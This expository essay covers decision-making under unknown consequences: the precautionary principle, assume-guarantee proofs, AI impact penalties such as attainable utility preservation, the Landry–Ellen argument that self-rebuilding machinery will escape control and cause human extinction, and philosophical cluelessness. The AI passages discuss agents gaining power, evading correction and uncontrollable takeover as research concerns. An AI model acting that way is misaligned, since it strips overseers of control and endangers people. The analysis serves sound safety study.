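The *precautionary principle* is a guide to when governments should impose a limit. Governments adopted a mild version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists and campaigners drew up a stronger version at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, and places the burden of proof on the activity's promoters.

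A ban prevents further effects from the banned product but doesn't limit the effects of whatever people use instead. Germany shut down its nuclear power stations for safety reasons, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the coal and gas burned in their place caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a general objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle on such cases. He argued that because there are risks on every side, the strong version forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between. It seems useful as a guide only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

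The philosopher Daniel Steel has replied that if a government bans a product because of a possible catastrophe, the same standard of evidence must not also count against the ban. Suppose a pesticide might plausibly wipe out the bees in a region, while a ban would at worst raise the price of apples. The principle then supports the ban without contradicting itself. But if the ban might plausibly cause a famine, the government has to compare the two threats, and the principle alone won't settle the matter. Steel's reply answers the charge of paralysis, but only for threats that someone has identified.

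A government can partly get around this by restricting products with a dangerous property, even if nobody knows what harm they might do. European chemicals law treats a substance as a very serious concern if it breaks down extremely slowly and accumulates strongly in living things, even if regulators haven't shown that it is poisonous. Such a rule would have applied to DDT before anyone knew that it thinned falcons' eggshells. It would not have covered CFCs, which last for decades but don't build up in animals. The rule may also restrict some substances that would never have hurt anyone.

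### Guarantees that depend on each other

Engineers who want firmer limits can try to prove them. This is hard because what one part does usually depends on the others, and nobody can examine every combination in a large system. There is less to examine when the parts interact weakly, as they do in a nearly decomposable system. In 1983 the British computer scientist Cliff Jones published another approach, for programs that run at the same time and interfere with one another. Each program comes with a statement of what it relies on from the rest and what it guarantees in return. Computer scientists call this general approach *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

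Suppose a pump keeps its draw under 50 litres a minute as long as the pressure stays under 4 bar, and a valve keeps the pressure under 4 bar as long as the draw stays under 50 litres a minute. An engineer would like to conclude that both limits always hold.

As it stands, this argument is circular. A system with a draw of 60 and a pressure of 5 breaks neither promise, because each part's condition has failed and so neither has to deliver anything. The proof becomes valid if the engineer can establish two more facts:

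1. Both quantities are within their limits when the system starts.
2. Each part keeps its promise slightly longer than its condition holds. If the pressure has stayed under 4 bar up to now, the draw will still be under 50 a moment later, and the same goes for the valve.

Now suppose that one of the limits eventually failed. There would have to be a first moment of failure. Up to that moment both conditions had held, so both parts still had to keep their promises at that moment, which contradicts the failure. Hence neither limit ever fails. In symbols, let *D*ₜ mean that the draw is within its limit at step *t*, and *P*ₜ that the pressure is:

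*D*₀ and *P*₀ hold; *P*₀, …, *P*ₜ imply *D*ₜ₊₁; *D*₀, …, *D*ₜ imply *P*ₜ₊₁; therefore *D*ₜ and *P*ₜ hold for every *t*.

The argument depends on the small delay, because if each part reacted to the other instantly, both could exceed their limits at the same moment without breaking either promise. The argument also requires that any broken promise be broken at a definite time. Suppose instead the pump's promise is to start eventually if the valve eventually opens, and the valve's promise is to open eventually if the pump starts. Both promises then hold even if the pump never starts and the valve never opens.

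Within the model, the result covers causes that nobody listed. The engineer doesn't need to know why the pressure might rise, only that the valve will hold it down. This approach requires checking each part, and it reduces performance somewhat because the limits have to leave a margin.

None of this protects the aquifer. A pump running all year at 50 litres a minute takes 26,280 cubic metres, and rain in the invented valley replaces 5 million cubic metres a year. The valley can support 190 such pumps, but a 191st would start to drain the aquifer. The proof also holds for the 191st pump, because it has no variable for the water underground. An engineer could add that variable and a limit on the total draw, but only after thinking of the aquifer.

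### Penalties for an AI system's impact

Some artificial intelligence researchers hoped to avoid this problem by limiting change in general. They worked on *agents*, programs that choose actions to earn a numerical reward. In a standard example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room, but forgets about a vase in the robot's shortest path. He could add a penalty for breaking vases, but he would also have to anticipate every other harm the robot might do. The researchers proposed a single penalty for the agent's overall effect on its surroundings, so that the designer would not have to list each harm.

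Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein set out several ways to assess an AI's impact in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). One compares the world if the AI is switched on with the world if it is not, using an enormous number of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If the AI barely changes any of them, it has probably not done anything drastic.

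They also considered how to get a large benefit from such cautious systems. In their example, people must aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI works out the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. Each assumes that the other's answer will be wrong, so it expects its own answer to make little difference. Together, their answers aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. But the example also shows that two systems with a small impact each can have an enormous impact together, and nothing ensures that this impact will be beneficial.

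In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, a penalty based on how many situations an agent can no longer bring about, compared with some baseline. A robot that moves a vase can put it back, so the penalty is small. If the robot smashes the vase, the penalty is larger because it can no longer bring about any situation in which the vase is intact.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, uses a set of extra goals instead. The agent isn't supposed to pursue these goals. It only estimates how well it could achieve each of them, and pays a penalty if an action changes that ability compared with doing nothing. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

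*R*(*a*) − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

*R*(*a*) is the ordinary reward, *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* after taking action *a*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the robot with the box, the figures might be:

| | Do nothing | Short path, through the vase | Long path, round the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Ability to arrange flowers | 6 | 0 | 6 |
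| Ability to sweep the floor | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ability to reach the door | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Average change in ability | 0 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Total if λ = 1 | 0 | 7.33 | 7.67 |

With λ at 1, the robot takes the long path, though nobody specified that breaking vases is bad. Below about 0.86, it goes through the vase. Above 24, the penalty outweighs the reward on either path, so the robot stays where it is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and his colleagues also wanted to discourage agents from acquiring power.

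The extra goals don't need to be sensible, since the agents in the published experiments avoided many side effects even though the researchers had generated the goals at random. A follow-up study in 2020, by Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, used a more complicated game in which patterns grow and die on a grid. With a penalty based on only one random goal, the agent finished most of its tasks while disturbing far fewer patterns.

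These results are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments used agents that learned by trial and error from a reward in small simulated worlds. Many current agents are built on a language model and act by running programs or browsing the web, where it is much harder to estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Their developers rely mainly on containment, through permissions, instructions and isolated computers.

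The idea is now used as one part of larger designs. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of attainable utility preservation among five ranked objectives meant to keep an AI system willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi also proved that no general method can decide whether a system that an attacker has altered will ever break these rules, although a check is possible for a limited number of steps.

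### Baselines, variables and small impacts

Every such penalty needs a baseline, and each of the obvious choices has a flaw. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause. The agent may then stop people from changing anything, for instance by taking food away before they can eat it.

Designers can instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and her colleagues demonstrated a flaw in this approach with a simulation in which a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so an agent designed to match that outcome puts it back on the belt. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But doing nothing is a poor standard for an agent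 halfway through a task, because it can cause harm, as when a driver lets go of the wheel on a motorway.

The choice of variables causes a similar problem. A penalty on every physical change would forbid almost any action, since walking across a room moves billions of air molecules. Designers can give more weight to changes that matter, but then they need to know what matters, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2018 that any measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful. Random goals help because many depend on the same basic conditions, such as the robot remaining able to move, but they don't help if the agent cannot represent the thing it damages. A robot that digs wells but has no concept of groundwater will predict no change in its abilities, so it will receive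 no penalty for draining the aquifer.

The penalties therefore save the designer a good deal of work, because the designer no longer has to say which changes are harmful. But they still depend on predicting the changes, so they do little about unawareness.

Small permitted impacts can also add up. Suppose each of 600 robots may dig a well if its own effect is below 2 per cent. The 601st well would shorten a 20-year water supply by only about ten weeks, or roughly 1 per cent, so every robot could dig. To limit the total, somebody has to set a shared budget and divide it among the robots, as the law with 500 permits did. That requires knowing how many robots there are and which quantity to ration. If the robots' effects interact, dividing the budget by the number of robots may not be enough.

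### The argument that some machinery has no safe limits

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argue that all such limits must eventually fail for machinery that learns and can produce and replace all its own parts without people. A fully automated economy would count, but today's AI systems would not, since people still build and repair the hardware. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen (2023) credits the technical reasoning to Landry, his mentor. *Limits to Control*, a page Ellen edited in 2025, defines safety modestly, as keeping the conditions the machinery creates within the range in which humans can survive.

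Ellen makes two claims. The first, *uncontainability*, is that nobody can guarantee that the chance of human extinction stays below any reasonable figure. The second, *convergence*, is that this chance approaches certainty over time. Convergence doesn't follow from uncontainability, because the chance could stay low even if nobody can guarantee that it will.

Will Petillo, who worked with Ellen on a summary but took no position on whether the argument is true, divided it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024). They come down to this:

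1. Any system that controls its effects has to detect, model, simulate, compare and correct them, and it can do none of these completely.
2. Machinery that repairs and rebuilds itself keeps changing, with effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Some changed parts will happen to act in ways that lead to more parts like them.
4. Such parts will spread at the expense of parts that serve the original goals, as in natural selection.
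5. Stopping this takes more control than any system can have.
6. Machines need conditions that are deadly to living things, and will outcompete them.

Landry and Ellen conclude that the machinery will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if it began with goals that suited people. This can happen without anyone intending it or the machinery having it as a goal. They call the process *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the material the machinery is made of. Ellen's example is silicon, which melts only above about 1,400 °C, while a human body needs surroundings close to room temperature.

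The opening premise is well supported. *The Power of Intelligence* argues from chaos theory that even an arbitrarily intelligent system cannot do well at some tasks, because uncertainty grows exponentially. But an unpredictable system can still have firm limits. The imaginary insect population was chaotic, but it never exceeded the most the land could support. The argument therefore depends on step 5 to show that the limits on prediction lead to unlimited damage.

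Ellen (2025) argues in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* that the machinery would evolve, because hardware wears out and some variants will be better than others at getting themselves reproduced. Anyone who denies this, he says, must assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever has the slightest advantage. This is a good argument that some selection would occur, but it leaves open whether harmful variants would spread despite efforts to remove them. If the number of copies of a harmful variant grows by 3 per cent in each round of replacement and inspectors then remove 5 per cent of them, the number halves about every 32 rounds. If the inspectors remove only 2 per cent, it doubles about every 74 rounds. The outcome depends on both rates, and nobody has measured either because the machinery doesn't exist.

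Ellen's answer to this model is that inspection removes the variants it can detect, so those that escape detection spread. The 5 per cent might therefore shrink over time, much as insects become resistant to a pesticide. But inspectors can improve too, and whether they would keep up is again a question of rates.

Petillo expressed the disagreement as a formula in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*. If *x* is an AI's capability, its effect on the world is

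*y* = *x*ᵃ − *x*ᵇ

where *a* describes how fast its power of control grows with capability, and *b* how fast the things it has to control grow. A positive *y* is good for the world. If *x* is 10, *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, then *y* is −900, and swapping the two exponents makes it +900. For any *x* above 1, the sign depends only on which exponent is larger. The formula states the dispute clearly, but it gives no reason to think that *b* is larger.

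### Objections and missing proofs

Readers of Petillo's summary agreed that step 5 was the main point in dispute. One objected that small errors don't have to build up into a failure, since people already run very complicated systems with few accidents, and a more intelligent system could have more backups and wider margins. A defender of the argument cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, despite the manufacturer's and regulator's checks and two earlier disasters with the same family of aircraft. That shows controls sometimes fail, which the objector had already accepted, and commercial flying has still become much safer over the decades. Ellen's stronger reply is that aircraft software stays fixed during a flight, whereas this machinery would keep rewriting its code and rebuilding its hardware. Engineers also learned from crashes, which nobody could do after an extinction.

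In an exchange with Petillo, a commenter called Dakara suggested that an AI could build 100 layers of defence, so that if one layer went wrong the other 99 would detect the fault. If each layer failed independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance that all 100 failed together would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But if a fault that would disable every layer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, total failure would be at least that likely, however many layers there were. Ellen's argument suggests that such shared faults are likely, because the defences would be made of the same changing machinery and would need controllers of their own.

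Dakara also thought that a well-meaning AI could read the argument and decide to stop modifying itself. Petillo asked at what point it would stop being the kind of system the argument is about. This reply protects the argument but narrows it to machinery that keeps changing, and people might still be able to build something very capable that doesn't.

Other readers asked about timing in the discussion of Ellen's 2025 essay. One remarked that the laws of thermodynamics also make human extinction inevitable, but that nobody would mention this without saying when. He expected a superintelligent AI to correct its errors so well that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. Ellen expects it to be fast because machines can copy code almost instantly, build parts in days or months, and start from functions that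 people have already developed. But he said that calculating the rate was "above my paygrade". Neither estimate comes with a derivation that readers could check.

Another reader suspected that the argument proves too much, because it seems to imply that no AI could keep any lasting preference other than for its own survival. Ellen could accept this for machinery that rebuilds itself endlessly, but he would then have to explain why no stable design is possible, which brings the argument back to step 5.

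The claim that the machines are incompatible with living things also needs more support. Factories already melt silicon at 1,400 °C close to people, because only the inside of the furnace has to be hot. Ellen calls this example misleading. He argues that temperature is easy to measure and contain, but that the machinery would need innumerable other conditions that nobody could track. He may be right, but his argument would be more convincing if he listed such conditions and gave evidence that they could not be contained inside a building.

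The published versions differ in how much they claim. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts, holds that safe machinery of this kind is impossible in principle. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, calls it strictly impossible for people to keep such machinery aligned from outside. Petillo aimed only to show that the argument is plausible, and left step 5 unproved. Ellen's 2023 essay omits the formal reasoning for brevity. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender answered that people first needed to understand the shape of the argument, since it uses an unfamiliar analytical language. One aim of Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, held in Louisville, Kentucky, in June 2025, was to formalise the subject. There is no public proof of step 5, so convergence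 remains a conjecture.

The claim that such machinery can't be contained is easier to defend, because nobody has shown how to guarantee its safety over centuries. Ellen thinks that, under the precautionary principle, this alone is reason never to build it. But nobody can guarantee the long-run safety of vaccines or bridges either, so the missing guarantee isn't enough to justify a ban. The case for a ban also depends on the possible loss being extinction, on some evidence that the danger is real, and on the ban not creating a comparable danger.

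## Choosing when most consequences are unknown (2000 to 2026)

A person can study an action's likely effects and limit the worst of them, yet still cause many others that she never examined. Some philosophers hoped she could safely ignore these. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that an action's effects spread out over time into many trifling changes, which are unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference in immediate results. He mostly claimed only that, without some such argument, judgements of right and wrong could not be even probable. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart was more confident in 1973, when he compared remote effects to the last ripples on a pond.

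### Why remote effects need not fade

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a century before the birth of Jesus. The bandit kills everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. Lenman supposes that she was an ancestor of Hitler. If so, the bandit's mercy contributed to millions of deaths some 2,000 years later.

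Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences alone determine whether it is right. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* outlines his argument. Actions that affect who is born usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many seemingly trivial actions help to cause such actions, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

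In *Cluelessness* (2016), the British philosopher Hilary Greaves shows that even a trivial action can change who is born. A man on his way home stops to help an old woman across the road. This changes when they each pass other people on the pavement, which delays some of those people by a few seconds. Some of the people delayed will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the man's help, and the number of people whose existence depends on it increases with each generation.

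Greaves also rejects the hope that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the others. The average total is 0, but the chance of a total of exactly 0 is less than 1 per cent. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 100 (the square root of 10,000), so totals of 80 or −120 would be unremarkable. If the action's foreseen benefit is 10, the action has about a 46 per cent chance of doing more harm than good.

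In Greaves's view, this means nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one action will turn out better than another. But a decision can depend on expected value. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help her does. The two stories cancel in the expected value, leaving only the benefit of the help. Someone who acts for a foreseen benefit of 10 is choosing sensibly, even though she will be right only slightly more than half the time.

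This reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives two possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejected the principle because it can contradict itself. Suppose all we know is that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. Dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves accepts that the principle fails without restrictions. She argues that some restricted version must be right, because people need one to interpret medical trials, or to give an unfamiliar coin an even chance of landing heads. Nobody has stated the restrictions exactly, but unlike the colours of books, the two stories about the dictator match in every detail.

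Other replies defend consequentialism even if we can't work out the expected values. A forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that what matters is a separate question from whether anyone can reliably track it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about whether we can know anything about the world outside our minds. Few philosophers stop believing in that world because of scepticism, and Dorsey thinks Lenman's argument gives them no better reason to abandon consequentialism. Both replies may be right about the theory, but they don't help anyone decide what to do.

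### Small biases at a large scale

The unknown effects cancel in expectation only if they are symmetric. Suppose each of the 10,000 effects has a 52.5 per cent chance of being +1, which makes its average 0.05 instead of 0. Nobody would notice such a bias in a single effect, but the expected total is 500, and the chance of a negative total is less than one in a million. If the bias is −0.05, the expected total is −500, and an action with a foreseen benefit of 10 is a serious mistake.

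| Number of effects | Typical spread | Expected total without bias | Expected total with a bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

The total bias grows in proportion to the number of effects, while the spread from chance grows with the square root of that number. Below 400 effects, the spread is larger than this bias, but at a million effects the bias is 50 times the spread. Whether the unknown effects are symmetric therefore matters more as the scale grows.

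The foreseen benefit of a widely used technology normally grows with scale too. If the foreseen benefit is 0.1 per unforeseen effect, 10,000 effects come with a benefit of 1,000, and symmetric surprises would almost never outweigh it. A bias of −0.05 per effect would halve the benefit at this scale or any larger one. Total harm would exceed the benefit only if the bias were stronger than −0.1.

These figures also assume that the effects are independent. If every pair of effects has a correlation ρ, the typical spread of *n* unbiased effects is

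√(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

With 10,000 effects, a correlation of 0.01 raises the spread from 100 to about 1,000. If the effects all go the same way, the total is either 10,000 or −10,000. The expected total is still 0, so correlation doesn't matter to someone who considers only expected value, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to avoid a disaster. The effects of copies of a technology are likely to be correlated because the copies share the same faults, as the computers in the CrowdStrike failure did. Effects can also offset one another. If every gain to one firm is an equal loss to its rival, the total is always 0.

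Someone may know that a bias exists without knowing its direction. If biases of +0.05 and −0.05 are equally likely, the expected total is 0, but the actual total will probably be near 500 or −500. She can call the two directions equally likely if she has no reason to expect either, but often she has reasons to expect each.

### Reasons that nobody can weigh

Greaves calls these *complex* cases, and her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Charity evaluators recommended it mainly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. Saving children also changes the size of the population. The survivors may have children of their own, and parents may have fewer babies when more children survive. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect could be larger than the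 direct benefit. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, citizens may put less pressure on their governments to provide them.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here because the arguments that the world has too many people rest on different evidence from the arguments that it has too few, and there is no agreed method for weighing them. A donor who puts the odds at fifty-fifty therefore hasn't shown that the arguments balance. The old woman's case is different because the story in which helping her produces a dictator has an exact counterpart in which refusing does.

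*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The distinction is certainly hard to draw. Helping the old woman might encourage onlookers to help others, or it might encourage her to go out alone more often in dangerous traffic. These tendencies are very weak, but the bias of 0.05 was also very weak.

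Greaves observes that people choosing a career, deciding whether to have children or voting on a war also have reasons on both sides that they cannot weigh, yet few of them feel paralysed. She concludes that donors may be too troubled by cluelessness, or her account may have missed what troubles them.

### If every option has unforeseen effects

Defenders of climate engineering replied to their critics that cutting emissions has unforeseen side effects too. This *parity reply* applies far beyond climate policy. If every option has unforeseen effects, then having them is not enough reason to reject one option in favor of another.

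*Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* tested whether the reply refutes the critics' premise that any action with unforeseen side effects is wrong. The reply alone does not refute it, because the software found no contradiction between the claims that every intervention has such effects and that any intervention with them is wrong. The refutation became valid only when the researchers added the premise that cutting emissions is not wrong. It therefore works against critics who want to cut emissions, but not against someone willing to condemn every intervention.

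A critic can also narrow the premise to say that it is wrong to use a technology that could cause a catastrophe as long as nobody can predict its side effects. Defenders would then have to show that cutting emissions could be catastrophic too.

The parity reply is weaker when one option has many more unforeseen effects than the other. Suppose one has 100 and the other has 10,000, and each effect is independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected total is 0 for both options, so the reply holds for people who go by expected value. But the standard deviation of the total is 10 for the first option and 100 for the second, which gives a cautious person a reason to prefer the first. If each effect has a mean of −0.05 instead, the expected totals are −5 and −500, and the reply fails even for people who go by expected value.

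Reversibility can make one option better than another even when both have the same reach and their effects are equally unknown at the start. Suppose two options each have an even chance of a total near 500 or near −500. If nobody can stop the first option once it starts, its expected total is about 0. With the second, people can tell after a tenth of the effects whether they are good or bad, and prevent the rest if they are bad. They then lose only about 50 in the bad case but still gain about 500 in the good one, so the expected total is about 225.

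Some climate engineering might be hard to stop. If particles in the upper atmosphere had offset decades of warming, suddenly ending the programme would let temperatures rise quickly. But the carbon dioxide that people would otherwise keep emitting is also very hard to remove, so critics would have to compare the reversibility of all the options, including doing nothing.

### Using a range of probabilities

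A donor who cannot weigh the reasons might still pick a probability and calculate the expected value. Many philosophers object that the probability would be arbitrary and prefer *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's uncertainty by a range or, more generally, a set of probability functions. One option is clearly better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every function in the set and higher on at least one.

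*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can pay for mosquito nets, which would save one child's life, or grant a wish to another, critically ill child. Either way, the world may later run short of resources.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future if resources run short | Future if they don't |
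|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor grants the wish, the chance of a shortage is 30 per cent and the expected total is 6. If she pays for nets, population growth might raise the chance to anything between 30 and 80 per cent, so the expected total could be anything from 15 down to −60. The nets are better only if the chance is below 36 per cent. Since the donor's range includes chances above and below that figure, neither option is clearly better.

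Greaves considers three rules for such a situation. The most liberal permits any option that no alternative beats on every probability in the range. It permits both donations, but both would also be permissible if they were equally good, and then nobody would have a reason for unease. A stricter rule permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any probability in the range. It forbids both donations, which makes the choice a moral dilemma even though neither gift is wicked. Under the third rule, there is no definite fact about whether either donation is permissible. Greaves thinks this best explains why such choices trouble people, but the donor can't use it to decide where to send the money.

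Trammell (2019, *Simplifying cluelessness*) notes that some people find the motivation for imprecise probabilities hard to grasp, or doubt that they create a new kind of decision, and he sketches an account of cluelessness that doesn't use them. Others complain that rules based on imprecise probabilities permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that a rule's usefulness is no evidence of how uncertain people ought to be. They add that knowing there are possibilities nobody has thought of should widen the range of probabilities, because there is no principled way to assign those possibilities a probability. This may be right, but a wider range also leaves more choices without an answer.

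### Setting some consequences aside

Kollin and colleagues want to recover the common-sense verdict that the donor should pay for the nets. They propose *bracketing*, in which she sets aside the consequences she cannot assess and decides based on the rest. In the simpler version, she considers each beneficiary separately and leaves out anyone for whom she cannot say which option is better. That excludes the future, so she compares 10 with 1 and buys the nets.

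The paper rejects this version because it can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose a government must choose between two plans for three people, and nobody has any idea how likely a wet year is.

| | Ann, Ben and Cat in a wet year | Ann, Ben and Cat in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Plan B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

The government cannot tell which plan is better for Ben or for Cat, so it leaves them both out of the decision and chooses plan A because it is better for Ann. But plan A produces a total of 11 whatever the weather, and plan B produces 20.

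The authors prefer a version based on the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one option is clearly better. Here the largest group is all three people, so the government chooses plan B. For the donor, it is the two children, so she still chooses the nets. If several groups cannot be enlarged and they favour different options, the rule does not settle the choice.

Even this version can rank options in a circle. In the next table, plan X beats Y and Y beats Z, because in each comparison only the effect on Ann is clear. But Z beats X, because Z's total is higher in both kinds of year.

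| | Ann and Ben in a wet year | Ann and Ben in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Plan Y | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Plan Z | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Someone who followed these rankings one step at a time might accept a slightly worse version of a plan she already had. *Bracketing Cluelessness* avoids this by having her compare whole sequences of choices in advance. She first excludes any sequence that includes a clearly worse choice, then applies bracketing to the rest. The paper acknowledges that this method may not always recommend gathering information when that seems necessary. A reader raised a similar objection in an online discussion of the paper, pointing out that the value of information can drop out of the calculation along with the effects it concerns.

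The philosopher Brian Hedden has objected to a related principle. He argues that being unable to compare two options for one person is different from their being equally good for that person. If they were equally good, a small reason on another person's behalf would settle the choice, but it need not do so when they can't be compared. Kollin and colleagues answer that this assumes what it has to prove, since they propose that a person for whom the options can't be compared provides no reason either way. They argue for bracketing on the grounds that it gives sensible answers in cases of cluelessness.

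Those answers depend on how the donor divides the beneficiaries. If she treats the child at risk of malaria and the future as a single beneficiary, she cannot say which option is better for it. She can then compare the options only for the other child, so under bracketing she should grant the wish. The authors suggest dividing the world finely, into short episodes of people's lives or small regions of space and time, which would separate the child from the future. They still need to explain why the right answer should depend on the division.

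A later proposal applies bracketing to uncertainty about morality itself. If a donor gives some weight to moral theories that cannot rank two options and some to theories that can, she follows the ones that can. This prevents a single theory that cannot rank the options from blocking every decision. But a donor who is 90 per cent confident in such a theory would then act on theories she thinks are probably false.

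According to Kollin and colleagues, bracketing generally favours helping people in the near future, because the distant effects are usually the ones nobody can assess. This is a form of myopia, but it wouldn't let the owners in the invented valley ignore later farmers. Suppose an owner would gain 10 from a new well and later farmers would lose anything from 0 to 100. He doesn't know how much they would lose, but he knows the well cannot help them, so he has to count them. Considering only the owner favours the well and considering only the farmers counts against it, but the comparison is unclear when everyone is considered together. Bracketing therefore gives him no verdict, and he still needs someone to measure the aquifer.
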